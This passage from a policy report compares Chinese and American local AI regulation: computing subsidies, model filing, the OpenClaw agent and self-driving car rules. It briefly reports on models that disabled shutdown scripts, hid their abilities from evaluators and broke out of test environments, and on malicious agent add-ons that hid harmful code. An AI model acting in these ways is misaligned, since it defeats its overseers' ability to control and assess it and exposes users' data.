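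Guizhou in the south-west chose this path in 2014, before any national computing plan. Guizhou Daily's *算力向西 活力奔涌* (2026) reports that the province uses more than 96 per cent of its computing power and that over nine tenths of its customers come from elsewhere. Guizhou's centres clearly have customers, but the newspaper belongs to the province and does not explain the 96 per cent figure, which might refer to capacity that customers have reserved. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) quotes experts at a Shanghai conference in November who warned that racked, allocated and effectively used capacity differ.

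This kind of success does not always enrich the host region. Guizhou's computing vouchers had paid out more than 138 million yuan by August 2026, and over nine tenths of the companies that received them were from outside the province. The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026) reports limited economic benefits for residents and high local debt. Guizhou, a poor province, is in effect subsidising computing for companies elsewhere, which may benefit China as a whole at Guizhou's expense.

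Inner Mongolia and Guizhou are among the hubs that Beijing designated in 2022, and the central government told them fairly precisely what role to play, so they do not prove that vague mandates produce specialisation. Provinces elsewhere appear to be copying one another more than specialising. In the 31 new provincial five-year plans, 27 promise high-quality datasets and 23 promise to strengthen or improve computing infrastructure. People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026) presents the same plans as evidence of variety, and some projects do suit their surroundings, such as a vehicle model in Anhui and wine industry data in Ningxia. In mid-2026 the north-east held only 0.9 per cent of national AI capacity, while the coastal east still held 55.9 per cent.

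Growing demand may fill some of the empty centres. By March 2026 Chinese users were consuming more than 140 trillion tokens (the units in which AI models process text) a day, over a thousand times as many as in early 2024. But idle centres will benefit only if their chips suit the new work, and many local centres bought chips before they knew who would use them. On this evidence, broad national goals and local rivalry together built capacity very fast but placed much of it badly, and the best results came where Beijing had also decided who should do what.

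### Conditions attached to the money

Cities competed mainly on money, offering companies vouchers, cheap power, free desks, tax breaks and investment funds. This differs from a regulatory race to the bottom and is consistent with Chang and colleagues finding few explicit loosenings of rules in written AI policy. A company that can collect several subsidies at once has less need to ask for lenient rules.

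The reported conditions for these subsidies concern revenue, staff numbers, purchases, the use of local platforms and the origin of the computing power. None requires a company to test AI systems for safety, report incidents or keep records of training data. Other rules that apply with or without a subsidy, such as the national measures on generative AI and provincial AI regulations, may well impose safety duties. But a city could easily use vouchers to enforce those duties by refusing payment to companies that had not complied. This would matter for Hangzhou's reward for open source models, for example, because users can remove a model's safeguards once they have downloaded it.

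Governments can attach precise requirements to computing projects, as China's environmental rules show. The 2022 programme told new data centre zones to use no more than 1.25 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computing equipment. Ningxia and Chongqing now require renewable sources to supply at least 80 per cent of the power for new computing infrastructure. Inspectors in any province can check these figures. The projects have no comparable numerical requirement for safety, partly because safety is harder to measure and partly, perhaps, because Beijing had not asked for one.

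Moving computing work between provinces also creates a gap in oversight. Huxiu reports that China has no established system for reviewing data security when a company trains a model on machines in another region, and warns that private data could leak. If a company used a Shanghai hospital's records in a Gansu computing centre, Gansu officials would want to keep the company's business and Shanghai officials would have no access to the machines. The patients' protection would then depend on the company, or on a national regulator willing to investigate in both places.

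Subsidies may also affect how cities enforce rules. If a regulator suspends an AI company's product, a city that has invested in the company through its own fund loses money, and a mayor who announced the company's arrival is embarrassed. Cities with large funds therefore have a motive for leniency that cities without them lack, even under the same national rule. This is an inference from the incentives, and the record of vouchers and construction contains no case of a city shielding a company for this reason.

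## Case study of Chinese AI safety rules

China's national AI rules bind companies directly, even those that take a city's computing vouchers. On some subjects, these rules are clearer than Beijing's instructions to its cities. Regulators have set numerical tests for what a chatbot may write about politics and a minimum size for the label on a synthetic image. Their requirements are much looser for powerful systems that might break into computer networks or resist human control.

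### From broad duties to numbers

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) led the drafting of three AI regulations in about two years. The 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms includes an order to spread "positive energy" and created a register of algorithms. A platform whose algorithm can sway public opinion must register it within ten working days of launch and describe its purpose. The regulation on "deep synthesis", China's term for deepfakes, took effect in January 2023. It requires companies to label synthetic content and register users under their real names, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

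The deep synthesis regulation called for a "conspicuous" label, a term two inspectors could easily have interpreted differently. Since September 2025, a mandatory national standard has required the lettering on a synthetic image to be at least 5 per cent as high as the image's shortest side, which an official in any province can measure. For example, an image 1,000 pixels wide and 800 high needs letters at least 40 pixels tall.

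The regulation on generative AI became looser before it became precise. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft that would have made companies guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, a requirement the Carnegie Endowment calls effectively impossible to meet. Scholars published objections, and companies, notably the search firm Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final version in July required companies only to take effective measures to improve these qualities. Developers could meet this standard, but it was unclear exactly what counted as compliance.

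TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, supplied the detail in February 2024. Its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services* require a company to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each risk involving "core socialist values" or discrimination and at least 20 for each of the others, such as breaches of privacy. Testers draw 1,000 questions at random, and the model must answer at least 90 per cent acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should refuse. A further sample contains questions that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses to talk about China. Each company writes its own questions, so the tests may differ in difficulty even though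 the pass marks are the same.

Newer rules combine precise and vague requirements. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions, chatbots designed for continuous emotional interaction. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, compares the regulation with its December draft. The final version bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14. The draft told companies to have a human take over the conversation if a user seemed suicidal, but the final version requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. It is much harder for an inspector to judge whether a company did all that was necessary than to check whether a human took over, and companies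 will probably differ in what they do.

### Filing a model

A company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must file its model if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most chatbots. Models used only internally are exempt. Filing has five main steps.

1. The company, or an outside assessor it hires, tests the model against TC260's requirements.
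2. The company applies to the cyberspace office of its province. It submits the safety assessment, its terms of service, its instructions to the people who label training data, its test questions and a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords.
3. The provincial office checks the documents, tries out the model and may send the company away to correct faults.
4. If the office is satisfied, it forwards the application to the CAC in Beijing, which carries out its own review.
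5. The CAC adds the service to a public list, and the company displays its filing number to users.

An app built on another company's filed model only has to register with the provincial office. By the end of 2024 the CAC had listed 302 filed services, and local offices had registered another 105.

Regulators in Beijing review every filed model, whichever province it comes from. This limits what a lenient province can do, just as the automatic water stations did by reporting straight to the capital. Registered apps do not get this review, although much of what can go wrong with an app depends on what its maker adds to the model, such as access to patients' records.

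Provincial offices have mixed motives. They answer to both the provincial Party committee and the CAC, and a province that wants to be known for AI wants its companies on the list. But an office that forwards a bad model risks embarrassment before the CAC. These pressures probably make the offices careful about political content, which Beijing will test again, and less predictable on subjects Beijing tests less.

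Local offices also decide how closely to check companies after a launch. In late 2025, Shanghai's cyberspace office ran a special enforcement campaign to make generative AI companies comply with the rules, according to *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird. Companies in provinces without such a campaign face the same rules but are less likely to be checked.

Enforcement also varies with company size. Qiheng Chen, a fellow at the Asia Society, told the news site Domino Theory that regulators scrutinise the big AI firms more strictly because compliance costs weigh more on start-ups. He said regulators think they need not worry about "the small potatoes" if the big platforms comply. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of inspectors when harm grows with the number of users, but it works less well when a small firm's product handles money or medical records.

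### The Cybersecurity Law and the missing general law

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to add an article on AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to support research on algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it gives developers no specific duties. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* reports that the amendments also expand enforcement. The maximum fine for the gravest security failures rose to 10 million yuan. The amendments therefore increased the penalties for network security breaches but set only a vague mandate on AI.

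China still has no general AI law. Caixin reported that on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, promised to speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" law and on safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Three days later the legislature's standing committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). It also ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

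Chinese scholars disagree about how detailed a unified AI law should be. Two earlier model laws by academic groups ran to about 30 pages each. In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page "basic law" that would leave the specifics to later regulations. It would prohibit uses such as large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors, and treat AI in hiring, courts and health care as high-risk. Concordia AI reports that two articles in state media that month argued against any unified law for now because it would be too rigid for a technology that changes so fast.

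A short basic law might make requirements more consistent, because it would give every province the same list of prohibited and high-risk uses. But its effect would depend on who wrote the specifics. If ministries wrote them, the result would resemble the generative AI rules, which began broad and gained numerical requirements within a year. If provinces wrote them, they could define "high-risk" differently under the same national law.

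### Shenzhen and Shanghai go first

Shenzhen and Shanghai had already offered their own definitions in regulations to promote the AI industry, which both cities adopted in autumn 2022. Shenzhen had unusual freedom to do so, since national law allows special economic zones to adapt national rules. DigiChina's *In China, Planning Towards AI Policy Paralysis* (2020) had predicted less local initiative. It argued that vague national plans under tightening Party control would make officials too nervous to experiment, and pointed to a general lack of rules for self-driving cars and medical software. The prediction was reasonable, and Gohli and Fischer's interviewees had described the same fear.

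The table compares the two with the national position in late 2026.

| | Shenzhen, 2022 | Shanghai, 2022 | National rules, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Computers or devices they control that simulate or extend human intelligence by perceiving, acquiring knowledge and reasoning | Theories, methods, technologies and systems that simulate or extend human intelligence and use knowledge to get the best results | No general statutory definition; the 2023 measures cover models that generate text, images, audio or video |
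| High-risk uses | Assessment beforehand and risk warnings | Compliance review of products on an official list | Voluntary guidance on grading risk |
| Medium- and low-risk uses | Disclosure beforehand, control afterwards | Disclosure beforehand, control afterwards | Voluntary guidance on grading risk |
| Ethics bodies | City ethics committee | City committee of ethics experts | Committees inside universities, research institutes and companies |
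| Leniency | Trials of low-risk products that lack a national or local standard but meet advanced international ones | Officials may list minor breaches that they will not penalise | Guidance favours supervised trials with room for error |

Shenzhen and Shanghai word their definitions of AI differently, but few products would count as AI in one city and not the other. The differences in their rules on high-risk uses could matter more. For example, software that ranks job applicants would face an assessment before use in Shenzhen if officials judged it high-risk, but it would face a compliance review in Shanghai only if it was on the city's high-risk list. Both cities left the details of their risk classes to later measures, so these local regulations were themselves vague mandates.

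Shanghai's leniency list will probably do little to encourage a race to the bottom, because national law on administrative penalties already requires officials not to punish minor breaches that cause no harm and that companies correct promptly. Publishing the list mainly lets companies know in advance what to expect. The list would weaken protection if officials began to include breaches that do cause harm, such as poor records of where training data came from, which make later faults hard to trace.

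Neither city gained much power to punish companies. Both regulations are promotion laws, as their titles indicate, and the power to fine a developer or suspend a product comes mostly from national statutes. Differences between the two regulations therefore affect a company's paperwork more than its maximum penalty. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) finds the same emphasis on promotion in local AI policy generally. It describes selective oversight rather than rigid enforcement, with AI companies helping to shape the rules they must follow.

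On ethics, the central government has since gone further than either city. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions required universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees, which must review projects before they start. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", which would have let any institution exempt itself. The final text dropped that phrase, making the requirement more consistent.

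The measures also allow an institution to buy its review from an outside service centre. Centres might compete for clients by being lenient, as credit rating agencies have sometimes done. The ministries partly guard against this by requiring a second review by experts for some high-risk projects and barring the same centre from carrying out both. State research institutes plan to write standards for the reviews, which should narrow the remaining differences.

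### OpenClaw, the agent that cities subsidised

Early in 2026, an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw became a craze in China. It could carry out tasks on a user's own device, such as sending emails, watching flight prices and finding doctors' appointments, instead of only answering questions. Users called using it "raising lobsters", and even grandmothers were installing it, according to *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026).

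Central cybersecurity authorities issued several warnings about the agent, and regulators published guidelines on avoiding privacy breaches and financial losses, while local governments planned subsidised offices and start-up grants for people building businesses with it. These offers fit the usual rivalry between neighbouring local governments. Lu Xu, an expert on Chinese law at Lancaster University, told Domino Theory that Jiangsu, for example, is under pressure from neighbouring Zhejiang because Hangzhou is becoming a leader in humanoid robots.

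These local governments had not disobeyed Beijing. Users had been warned about what could go wrong, but nothing was forbidden, so a district could cite the national drive to spread AI, pay for desks and leave the risks to the people who used them. Beijing had encouraged the spread of AI without setting a firm limit, or what Ang calls a red directive, and she expects confusion in this situation.

The grants went to the companies that regulators watch least. A one-person business that lets an AI agent read its clients' emails is what Qiheng Chen calls a small potato. If the agent leaks those emails, many of the victims will live in other cities, while the host city keeps the new company and the credit for attracting it. The same kind of spillover led both provinces to choose the lax rule in the two-province example.

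*China sounds alarm over AI 'skills' that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reports that in June the national cyber emergency centre, CNCERT, warned about malicious "skills", add-ons that give an agent new abilities. It said they could trick users into running software that mines cryptocurrency and could expose sensitive data. In an earlier study that Concordia AI summarises, an automated attack hid harmful code in the helper scripts of such add-ons and succeeded 95 per cent of the time across four language models, while cruder attempts to slip in instructions succeeded 11 per cent of the time.

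The conflict between the warnings and the grants was never resolved. By September enthusiasm had faded, largely because the software was hard to use and expensive to run, and the United States had more copies in operation than China. Capelouto does not credit the warnings for the decline. The episode therefore gives no evidence on whether Beijing would have stopped the cities if the craze had continued or an agent had caused a serious accident. It does show that a central warning and a local subsidy for the same risky product could coexist for some months.

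The central government's lasting response was to plan technical standards. In April TC260 published a report on agents that identifies 11 security threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Concordia AI interprets this as a move from one-off warnings to systematic governance. If the committee keeps to its timetable, cities could promote agents for up to two years before all six standards exist.

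### Strict on content, loose on capability

A common hypothesis is that China is strict and uniform on political content but vague about the technical risks of powerful models. The claim about political content is largely right. The 31 risks, the question counts and the pass marks apply nationwide, and the CAC repeats the provincial review. In July 2026, the campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reported that Chinese models still reflected political and ideological restrictions. This is evidence that the rules work as intended, though HRIC did not compare models from different provinces.

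The rules on image labels and the ban on virtual partners for minors are as precise as the rules on political content, though neither is mainly about politics. Regulators seem to specify closely what a system shows its users, but they mostly do not specify what it is capable of doing. One reason may be that anyone can look at a label or read an answer, while measuring a dangerous ability takes specialised tests.

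In its 2024 requirements, TC260 tells developers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to misuse for malware or for biological or chemical weapons. But none of these dangers is named among the 31 risks that companies must test for, so a developer could meet every numerical requirement without testing for them.

TC260's main document on technical risk is its AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third version in three years. The second version warned that criminals could use open-source models to train malicious ones, but its only countermeasure was to strengthen assessment, a response the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found unsatisfying. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026) is far more specific about risks. It describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, hid their abilities from evaluators, and broke out of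 test environments into real systems to improve their scores. It also includes a separate appendix on managing the risks of agents and sets the aim of keeping AI under human control at all times.

Its advice is still loose in places. Developers and officials should grade risk by a system's use, level of intelligence and scale, and take timely measures against threats to human survival. Promoting innovation is the "first priority", while safety is the starting point and the goal, so an official who has to choose between the two could defend either choice by citing the same paragraph.

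Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law said in an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is not compulsory, but that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies and that following it earns customers' trust. Voluntary guidance can still matter a great deal to a company that needs something from the regulator. A large developer that expects to file its next model has good reason to follow it, while a small firm that registers an app at a provincial office has less.

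The generative AI measures are a good precedent for the view that the standards are closing the gap. They were vague in July 2023, and seven months later TC260 had turned them into pass marks. The website Geopolitechs argues that the CAC deliberately works this way, relying on the committee's annual framework instead of rushing out new binding rules. Work on technical risk has also sped up. TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, and the journalist Richard Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models in July 2026. In September the regulator flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of its misuse in biology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026).

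The content rules are a weaker precedent than they appear, because the CAC already knew what it wanted from them and only needed specific numbers. Chinese institutions have not agreed on how urgent the risk of losing human control is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The reported benchmark covers data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact), and TC260's agent report concentrates on near-term problems such as leaks and unauthorised use of tools. These are useful subjects for standards, but a model could do well on all of them and still hide its abilities from evaluators.

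Tests of the models support the same conclusion. Concordia AI, which monitors leading models independently, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after an update to its monitoring platform, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold. Part of that rise comes from more capable models and would have happened under any rules, but it does mean that the standards have to keep up with quickly changing risks.

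Every province has the same framework, so the vagueness about technical risk is the same everywhere. Provinces will differ in enforcement and protection, depending on how seriously a provincial office takes a voluntary document and how much money its city has put into the company concerned. Binding standards attached to the filing process would remove much of this variation for large developers, but would do less about tools like OpenClaw, which people download and run on their own machines. TC260 acknowledges that developers of open-source models cannot repair every copy at once, and no provincial office can send a downloaded copy back for correction.

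## Case study of self-driving cars in both countries

Self-driving cars are one of the few AI technologies where the effect of differing local rules might be visible in accident records. A city can refuse a number plate to a self-driving car but can't similarly block a downloaded AI agent, and serious crashes usually result in police reports. China and the United States both let local governments write the early rules, and both are now working on national rules after a series of crashes and breakdowns.

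Engineers classify driving automation by level. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human driver pays attention throughout. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some conditions but may ask the driver to take over. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, needs no driver as long as the car stays within set limits, such as one part of a city.

### Shenzhen and the cities that followed

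Shenzhen's self-driving car regulation, the first by a Chinese city, took effect in August 2022. The regulation, available in English as Shenzhen Justice Bureau's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone* (2024), allows a company to sell a self-driving car in the city if the car is in the national catalogue of vehicle products or a separate Shenzhen catalogue. The city writes the technical standards for its own catalogue and can limit how people use the cars listed there.

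The regulation is fairly exact about testing, driverless use and liability. If a company tests a car on the road without permission, the police take the car and the company pays a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan. A fully automatic car may run without a driver or manual controls only on roads that the traffic police have designated. If a car is at fault in a crash, the driver pays compensation, or the owner or manager does if there is no driver. They can claim the money back from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the damage. Cars must also store data from at least the 90 seconds before an accident, which helps investigators decide who was responsible.

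Other cities soon wanted the industry too. The Shenzhen government planned to have more than 1,000 driverless vehicles on its roads by the end of 2025 and become a leading city for the industry. Wuhan announced its regulation on 30 December 2024, Beijing passed one the next day, and Guangzhou's was awaiting provincial approval, according to Caixin's *China Clears More Obstacles for Robotaxis* (2025). By mid-January 2025, more than 50 cities had rules of some kind, as An reported in *Over 50 Chinese Cities Issue Self-Driving, Intelligent Connected Vehicle Rules*.

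Beijing's regulation covers cars at Level 3 and above. Reuters' *Beijing to boost driverless vehicle use* (2024) reports that a car must pass road testing and a safety assessment before its operator can apply for road trials, and that the city supports self-driving private cars, buses, trams and taxis. Wuhan also wrote its regulation to promote the industry. Shanghai requires operators to have remote monitoring, insurance and trained staff who can take control in an emergency, according to the Shanghai government (2024).

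Even the categories of automation differ from those used elsewhere. In Shenzhen a "highly automatic" car must have a driver, whereas the American definition of Level 4, "high driving automation", requires none. A robotaxi with an empty front seat would have to count as "fully automatic" in Shenzhen, so a company could not assume that approval in one place carried over to another. Shenzhen eases this problem by letting companies reuse documents from tests in other provinces, along with a new safety declaration. This saves time, but Shenzhen then relies partly on another local government's checks.

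In *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing*, Yu, Zhu and Zheng (2024) argue that national legislation is premature and expect local laws to build up experience for it. The four-province example supports them if cities try different approaches. But a robotaxi company is likely to run much the same software in every city, so a fault could appear in all of them, whatever each city's rules require.

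### The breakdown in Wuhan

On the night of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped at about the same time on the roads of Wuhan. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Oddity Central, 2026) cites the city's traffic police for the number and reports that some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes. Some could not open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Emergency call buttons failed in some cars, and at least one rear-end collision reportedly followed, according to South Korea's Electronic Times.

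Shenzhen requires driverless cars to be able to respond to a fault by switching on their hazard lights and pulling over, or by reducing the danger in another way, such as slowing down or handing control to a remote operator. A car that stopped on an elevated road in Wuhan would probably have broken such a rule. But testing one car at a time could easily miss the problem, because remote operators who can rescue one stranded car may be unable to rescue a hundred at once.

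China then suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months, and they were back in force by July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Momenta was one company that benefited, receiving a licence to test robotaxis in Shenzhen (Tessier, 2026, *Robotaxis en Chine*). The freeze applied to every city regardless of its own rules and record. This made protection more consistent for a few months, but it delayed companies whose cars had not stalled.

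In August the industry ministry announced China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Before the announcement, the ministries had mostly approved products one at a time, including two Level 3 models in 2025. According to China Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must manage safety from design through to use on the road, and run simulations, closed-course tests and road trials before deployment. Level 3 cars must monitor whether the driver is able to take over, and buyers must learn what the system cannot do.

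The standard applies to vehicles and their makers. Cities will presumably still choose the streets and licence the taxi services, but a car on Shenzhen's own list should no longer face a weaker safety test than a car in Beijing.

The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives some of the reasons for the new standard. The ministry wanted to prevent misuse of the technology, a United Nations agency had adopted global rules in June with China's support, and Beijing had promised tighter enforcement after a fatal crash in 2025 involving a Xiaomi car. However, the standard begins at Level 3, so it would not have covered the Xiaomi car, whose driver was using assisted driving, a Level 2 function.

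A central requirement that automated systems match the safety of human drivers is also vague. Two inspectors could disagree about whether that means an average driver or a careful and sober one, and about how many kilometres of testing would prove that a system meets the standard. The detailed test procedures will determine how consistently it is applied.

### California, Arizona and Texas

In the United States, the federal government regulates how companies build cars, while states handle licensing, insurance and traffic law. This division leaves it unclear who should judge a computer's driving. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued voluntary guidance on automated driving in 2017 and last added to it in 2020, according to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

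California filled the gap with permits. Its motor vehicle department licenses testing and deployment, and its utilities commission licenses passenger service. Arizona and Texas let companies start with much less paperwork, and a 2017 Texas law stopped cities from adding their own rules. A company operating in all three states has to learn three systems, which Torque News' *End Regulatory Wild West*, an opinion piece supporting federal legislation, calls a logistical nightmare.

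The best-known case of a company moving to a laxer state is Uber's. In December 2016 it put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a test permit, and California revoked the cars' registrations. Uber sent them to Arizona, where the governor publicly welcomed them. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, and the governor suspended Uber's testing within days. Federal investigators mainly blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight. The case closely matches the theory of a race to the bottom, though California's permit requirement might not have saved Herzberg, since a distracted safety driver could have killed someone in San Francisco too.

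California's rules had the opposite effect in 2023. A robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting its vehicles' safety. Within days Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, including in Texas and Arizona, where no regulator had ordered it to stop. California's strictness had in effect protected residents of other states. Cruise probably acted more because of the damage to its reputation than because of the cost of running two versions of its software, so the mechanism differed from Vogel's California effect.

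Companies' choices of location since then do not show a general move away from strict rules. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi operator, runs large services in both San Francisco and Phoenix. Firms also choose cities for their weather, engineers and potential customers, so a new service in Texas is weak evidence that the state's rules attracted the company.

Texas has since become stricter, with a new law that requires companies to obtain authorisation before they run commercial vehicles without a driver. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the law and two incidents in the state that spring, in which one Waymo car tried to drive the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane and another entered floodwater. Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles after the flood incident. States are also writing rules for driverless trucks amid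 lawsuits and public wariness (Chenoweth, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, 2026).

State agencies license the robotaxis in San Francisco, and the city has no permit power of its own. Its leaders have turned to the federal government for a clear rule. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that they complained about robotaxis that caused traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctioned during a power cut. They support a federal bill to stop robotaxis from obstructing emergency crews.

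### The crash-reporting order

One federal requirement applies in every state. In June 2021, NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 systems, and to report the most serious within 24 hours. The crash reports it had been receiving were limited and inconsistent across manufacturers, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The order sets no driving rules, and states can still set strict permit requirements or none.

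The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A crash counts if the system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. The table shows the deadlines, which run from the day a company learns of the crash.

| What happened | Level 3 to 5 systems | Level 2 systems |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
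| A vehicle needed towing, with none of the above | 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Other property damage of $1,000 or less | By the 15th of the next month, in some cases only, such as when no other vehicle was involved | No report |

A company that fails to report faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Two officials reading these rules would nearly always agree on whether a company had broken them. Cruise paid $1.5 million in 2024 because its reports on the San Francisco crash left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

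The Trump administration kept the crash-reporting order, which many people had expected it to abolish. The version that took effect in June 2025 has the same structure but eases the duties, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies now have five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and they no longer have to report most minor collisions. The advocacy group Consumer Reports, in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that the changes did little about companies that under-report.

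The longer deadline probably matters less than the $1,000 threshold. Regulators often take months to investigate a defect, so four extra days make little difference, but minor crashes can reveal a pattern before anyone is badly hurt. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a robotaxi developer, partly because of reports the company had filed under the order. NHTSA had identified 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat, and the one reported injury was minor. Cars had changed lanes into other vehicles and hit objects that partly blocked the road. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to correct their software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Texas has light rules, but the federal reporting requirement helped bring about the recall.

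The order's precise definition of a crash also limits what companies must report, because it requires a physical impact. If a hundred robotaxis stalled in Houston, as they did in Wuhan, and trapped their passengers without hitting anything, the operator would not have to report it under the order. The same is true of a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine. In July 2026 NHTSA's head said there was a "clear pattern" of such interference, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The agency can investigate incidents that are not crashes, but the order does not require companies to tell it about them.

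### Why raw crash counts mislead

These reports cannot show whether Californians are safer than Texans. NHTSA warns that its totals may exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies may report the same one. A company must report only the crashes it knows about, so a firm whose cars transmit data after every bump will report more crashes than a firm that relies on customer complaints. A fall in reports after June 2025 may reflect the new reporting threshold rather than better driving.

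Even perfect crash counts would need to be adjusted for distance, since a state with twice as many crashes may have ten times as much robotaxi traffic. Crashes per million miles are a better measure but can still mislead. Suppose identical cars have 2 crashes per million miles on motorways and 6 on city streets. They would average 2.4 in a state where 90% of their driving is on motorways and 5.6 in a state where 90% is on city streets. The second state would look more than twice as dangerous, though the cars are the same and its rules may be stricter.

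Strict states may also attract more careful companies, or lead companies to limit service to easier roads. A better study would follow the same company's cars on similar roads before and after a state changed its law. Texas's new authorisation system makes such a study possible, though the effect of the law would be hard to separate from that of software updates in the same months.

Comparisons between Chinese cities would face the same problems, and much of the public evidence there comes from single incidents such as Wuhan's. That incident is good evidence that local approval did not prevent a mass failure, but it does not show that Wuhan's rules were worse than Shenzhen's, because Wuhan had a large driverless fleet, so more cars could fail at once.

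### National standards in the United States

NHTSA now wants binding tests of how automated cars drive. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that the agency would identify the driving skills these cars need and finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). He wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. Waymo had recently suspended motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and some had repeatedly failed to stop for school buses.

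The agency is also removing older requirements that assume a human driver. In June 2026 it proposed no longer requiring a brake pedal in cars that no human will drive. These cars would still have to stop within the same distance, but the standard does not cover whether they brake at the right moment. The same month, NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for self-driving cars. Covington reports that companies had suggested few would join, while safety advocates thought a voluntary scheme would not be comprehensive enough. The United States also supported the United Nations rules that China backed, but they have no force there until NHTSA writes its own version.

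Congress has made more progress on trucks than on cars. In May 2026 a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that would give the government two years to write a national standard for driverless trucks. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, explain that a manufacturer would have to show, in a documented "safety case", that its truck was at least as safe as one with a human driver. The bill would also write the crash-reporting duty into law and require a human on board school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous cargo.

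The SELF DRIVE Act, which would cover passenger cars, is the third bill of that name since 2017, and the first two failed. A House panel approved it 12 to 11 in February 2026, according to Briceno's *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (2026). By June, the responsible committee still had no bipartisan agreement on it. The bill would set federal safety standards, override state laws on self-driving cars, and replace the crash-reporting order with a national database. States could read the database but could not demand the same reports themselves, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

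The bill also relies on safety cases. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected that companies would not routinely have to submit them to the regulator, according to Smart Cities Dive. If the bill passed in that form, California could lose its permits, and federal officials might see the safety cases that replaced them only after a crash.

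## Comparison of three state laws on frontier AI

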